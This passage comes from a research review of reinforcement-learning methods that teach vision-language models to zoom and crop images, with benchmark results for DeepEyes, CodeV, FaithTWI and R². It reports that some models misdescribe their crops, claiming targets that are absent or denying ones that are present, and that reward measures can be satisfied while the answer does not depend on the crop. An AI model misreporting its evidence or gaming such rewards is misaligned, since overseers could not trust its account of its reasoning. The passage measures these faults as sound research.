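The starting model scored 57.6% without zooming, so most of the improvement comes from practice on the questions without the tool. The contrastive reward added about a point over the fixed bonus, but that advantage depended on the starting model. On InternVL, it was 0.6 points after further training. On Gemma, where the researchers could not complete the further training, the contrastive version scored lowest of the three that could zoom.

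To check where the models looked, the researchers created pictures with a numbered grid of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The model had to name what was in a given cell. The model trained with the fixed bonus chose crops that covered 90.4% of the right cell on average, compared with 86.8% for the contrastive reward, which was designed to measure a crop's effect. After further training, the figures were 95.1% and 93.1%. The contrastive reward therefore led to no better crops than the fixed bonus, though both led to much better crops than Mini-o3's, which covered 64.6% of the right cell.

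The contrastive version also zoomed when it had no reason to. On 100 large pictures in which a single muffin or chihuahua filled the frame, it zoomed 99 times, nearly always into the printed cell number in the corner. It identified 72% of the subjects correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A version trained with a curiosity bonus identified 81%. When Helm and Gurevych added a small penalty for each zoom, the model stopped zooming.

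In these experiments, the method improved accuracy somewhat and taught the model to find its target. The reward measured how strongly the text depended on the crop, but the backpack example shows that a model can score well on such a measure while its answer stays the same. Helm and Gurevych did not test the finished models by replacing their crops and counting how many answers changed.

### Choosing questions that need a crop

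Zhao and colleagues changed the questions instead. Because they suspected that fewer training questions require a crop as a model improves, their method checks every candidate question against the current state of the model. It keeps a question only if

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole image alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. The model receives the correct crop only for this check and has to find it by itself in training. Over 40 training steps, 22.6% of the questions passed.

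The method needs questions about small details with known locations, so the researchers had other models write 13,000 of them, mostly about objects no more than 64 pixels wide. For some questions, they hid the target, so the correct response was "the answer cannot be determined." They also made the same kind of edit in other pictures, but away from the target, so that those questions could still be answered. Otherwise the model could have learned that any trace of editing meant there was no answer.

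Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 1,000 worked examples. Some showed how to recognize that a crop had missed the target and try again. During reinforcement learning, the model received extra reward for answering correctly without cropping, but only on questions it could already answer reliably without a crop.

The researchers tested the finished model, FaithTWI, on V\* by replacing its first crop with either a crop that showed the target or a random crop that did not. They then checked what the model wrote about the replacement.

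| Model | Denied a target that was there | Reported a target that was not there | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |
| FaithTWI without question selection or the bonus for direct answers | 8.9% | 7.4% | 91.9% |
| FaithTWI without the worked examples | 0.0% | 96.3% | 51.9% |

DeepEyes almost always reported the target and CodeV usually denied it, so neither model's response was a good guide to whether the target was in the crop. FaithTWI could distinguish crops with the target from those without it. It was still right 91.9% of the time when trained without question selection or the bonus, so selection did not account for most of the improvement. Without the 1,000 worked examples, which explicitly taught it to describe each crop and state whether the target was visible, it reported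 targets as indiscriminately as DeepEyes.

Selection had a clearer effect on whether the model kept zooming. With the bonus for direct answers but no selection, the share of attempts that used a crop fell below 1% within 24 steps. Selection and the bonus together raised accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 71.9% to 77.3% but left accuracy on V\* unchanged at 90.1%.

The finished FaithTWI model gained more from zooming than earlier models did. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with zooming and 71.5% without, while a version trained without the tool scored 70.6%. DeepEyes and CodeV gained between 1 and 1.5 points from zooming on the same benchmark. FaithTWI also stated an answer before its first crop on 20.4% of the V\* questions, compared with 88.0% for DeepEyes.

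This is the strongest evidence among these methods that training changed how a model uses its crops, but it does not show that a particular answer depended on a particular crop. Zhao and colleagues point out that their replacement test covers only the first response after a crop, not the final answer. Replacing a single crop may not change the final answer even in a model that reads its crops well, because the model can zoom again. When FaithTWI's first crop showed the wrong region, the model detected this and zoomed again in 92.4% of the cases that human annotators examined, and its next crop was real.

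### Penalizing redundant calls

It would be better for a model not to zoom if it already has the evidence. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) estimated how often this is the case by comparing a model's repeated attempts at each question with and without tools. Tools clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in each of seven benchmarks. On V\* and HR-Bench, the model could reliably answer more than 60% of the questions either way.

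Their score for a single call again uses the text that follows a crop. It takes the average log-probability of each piece of that text, once with the real crop and once with random crops of the same size, and subtracts:

*d* = average log *P*(text | real crop) − average log *P*(text | random crops)

Helm and Gurevych reward a large difference, while Zhao, Wang and Yang treat a small difference as a sign that the tool call was redundant and penalize the model for it. They compare penalties only among correct attempts at the same question, so a model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. They penalize every tool call on questions that don't need tools.

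They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with this method and, for comparison, with the same data and settings but no penalty for tool calls. The penalty reduced the average number of calls per question by 12.39%, from 1.13 to 0.99. Average accuracy was almost the same, 68.13% compared with 67.98%, but accuracy fell from 92.15% to 89.01% on V\* and rose from 56.64% to 58.41% on ZoomBench. On questions where tools had previously done harm, the model made about a quarter fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 13.86 points.

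Even with the penalty, the model averaged 1.00 calls per question on V\*, although most of those questions don't need a call. It seems to have learned to avoid extra crops more than to recognize when it doesn't need any.

A low score, like a low Visual Evidence Gain, doesn't distinguish a crop the model didn't need from one it needed but ignored. A penalty discourages cropping in both cases, but it doesn't teach the model to read the crop. It can still make the record of crops less misleading, because a model that answers from the whole photograph or from habit no longer adds a crop that played no part in its answer. Giving the model only local glimpses would prevent it from relying on the whole photograph, but it would then have to search for details it could otherwise have seen at once.
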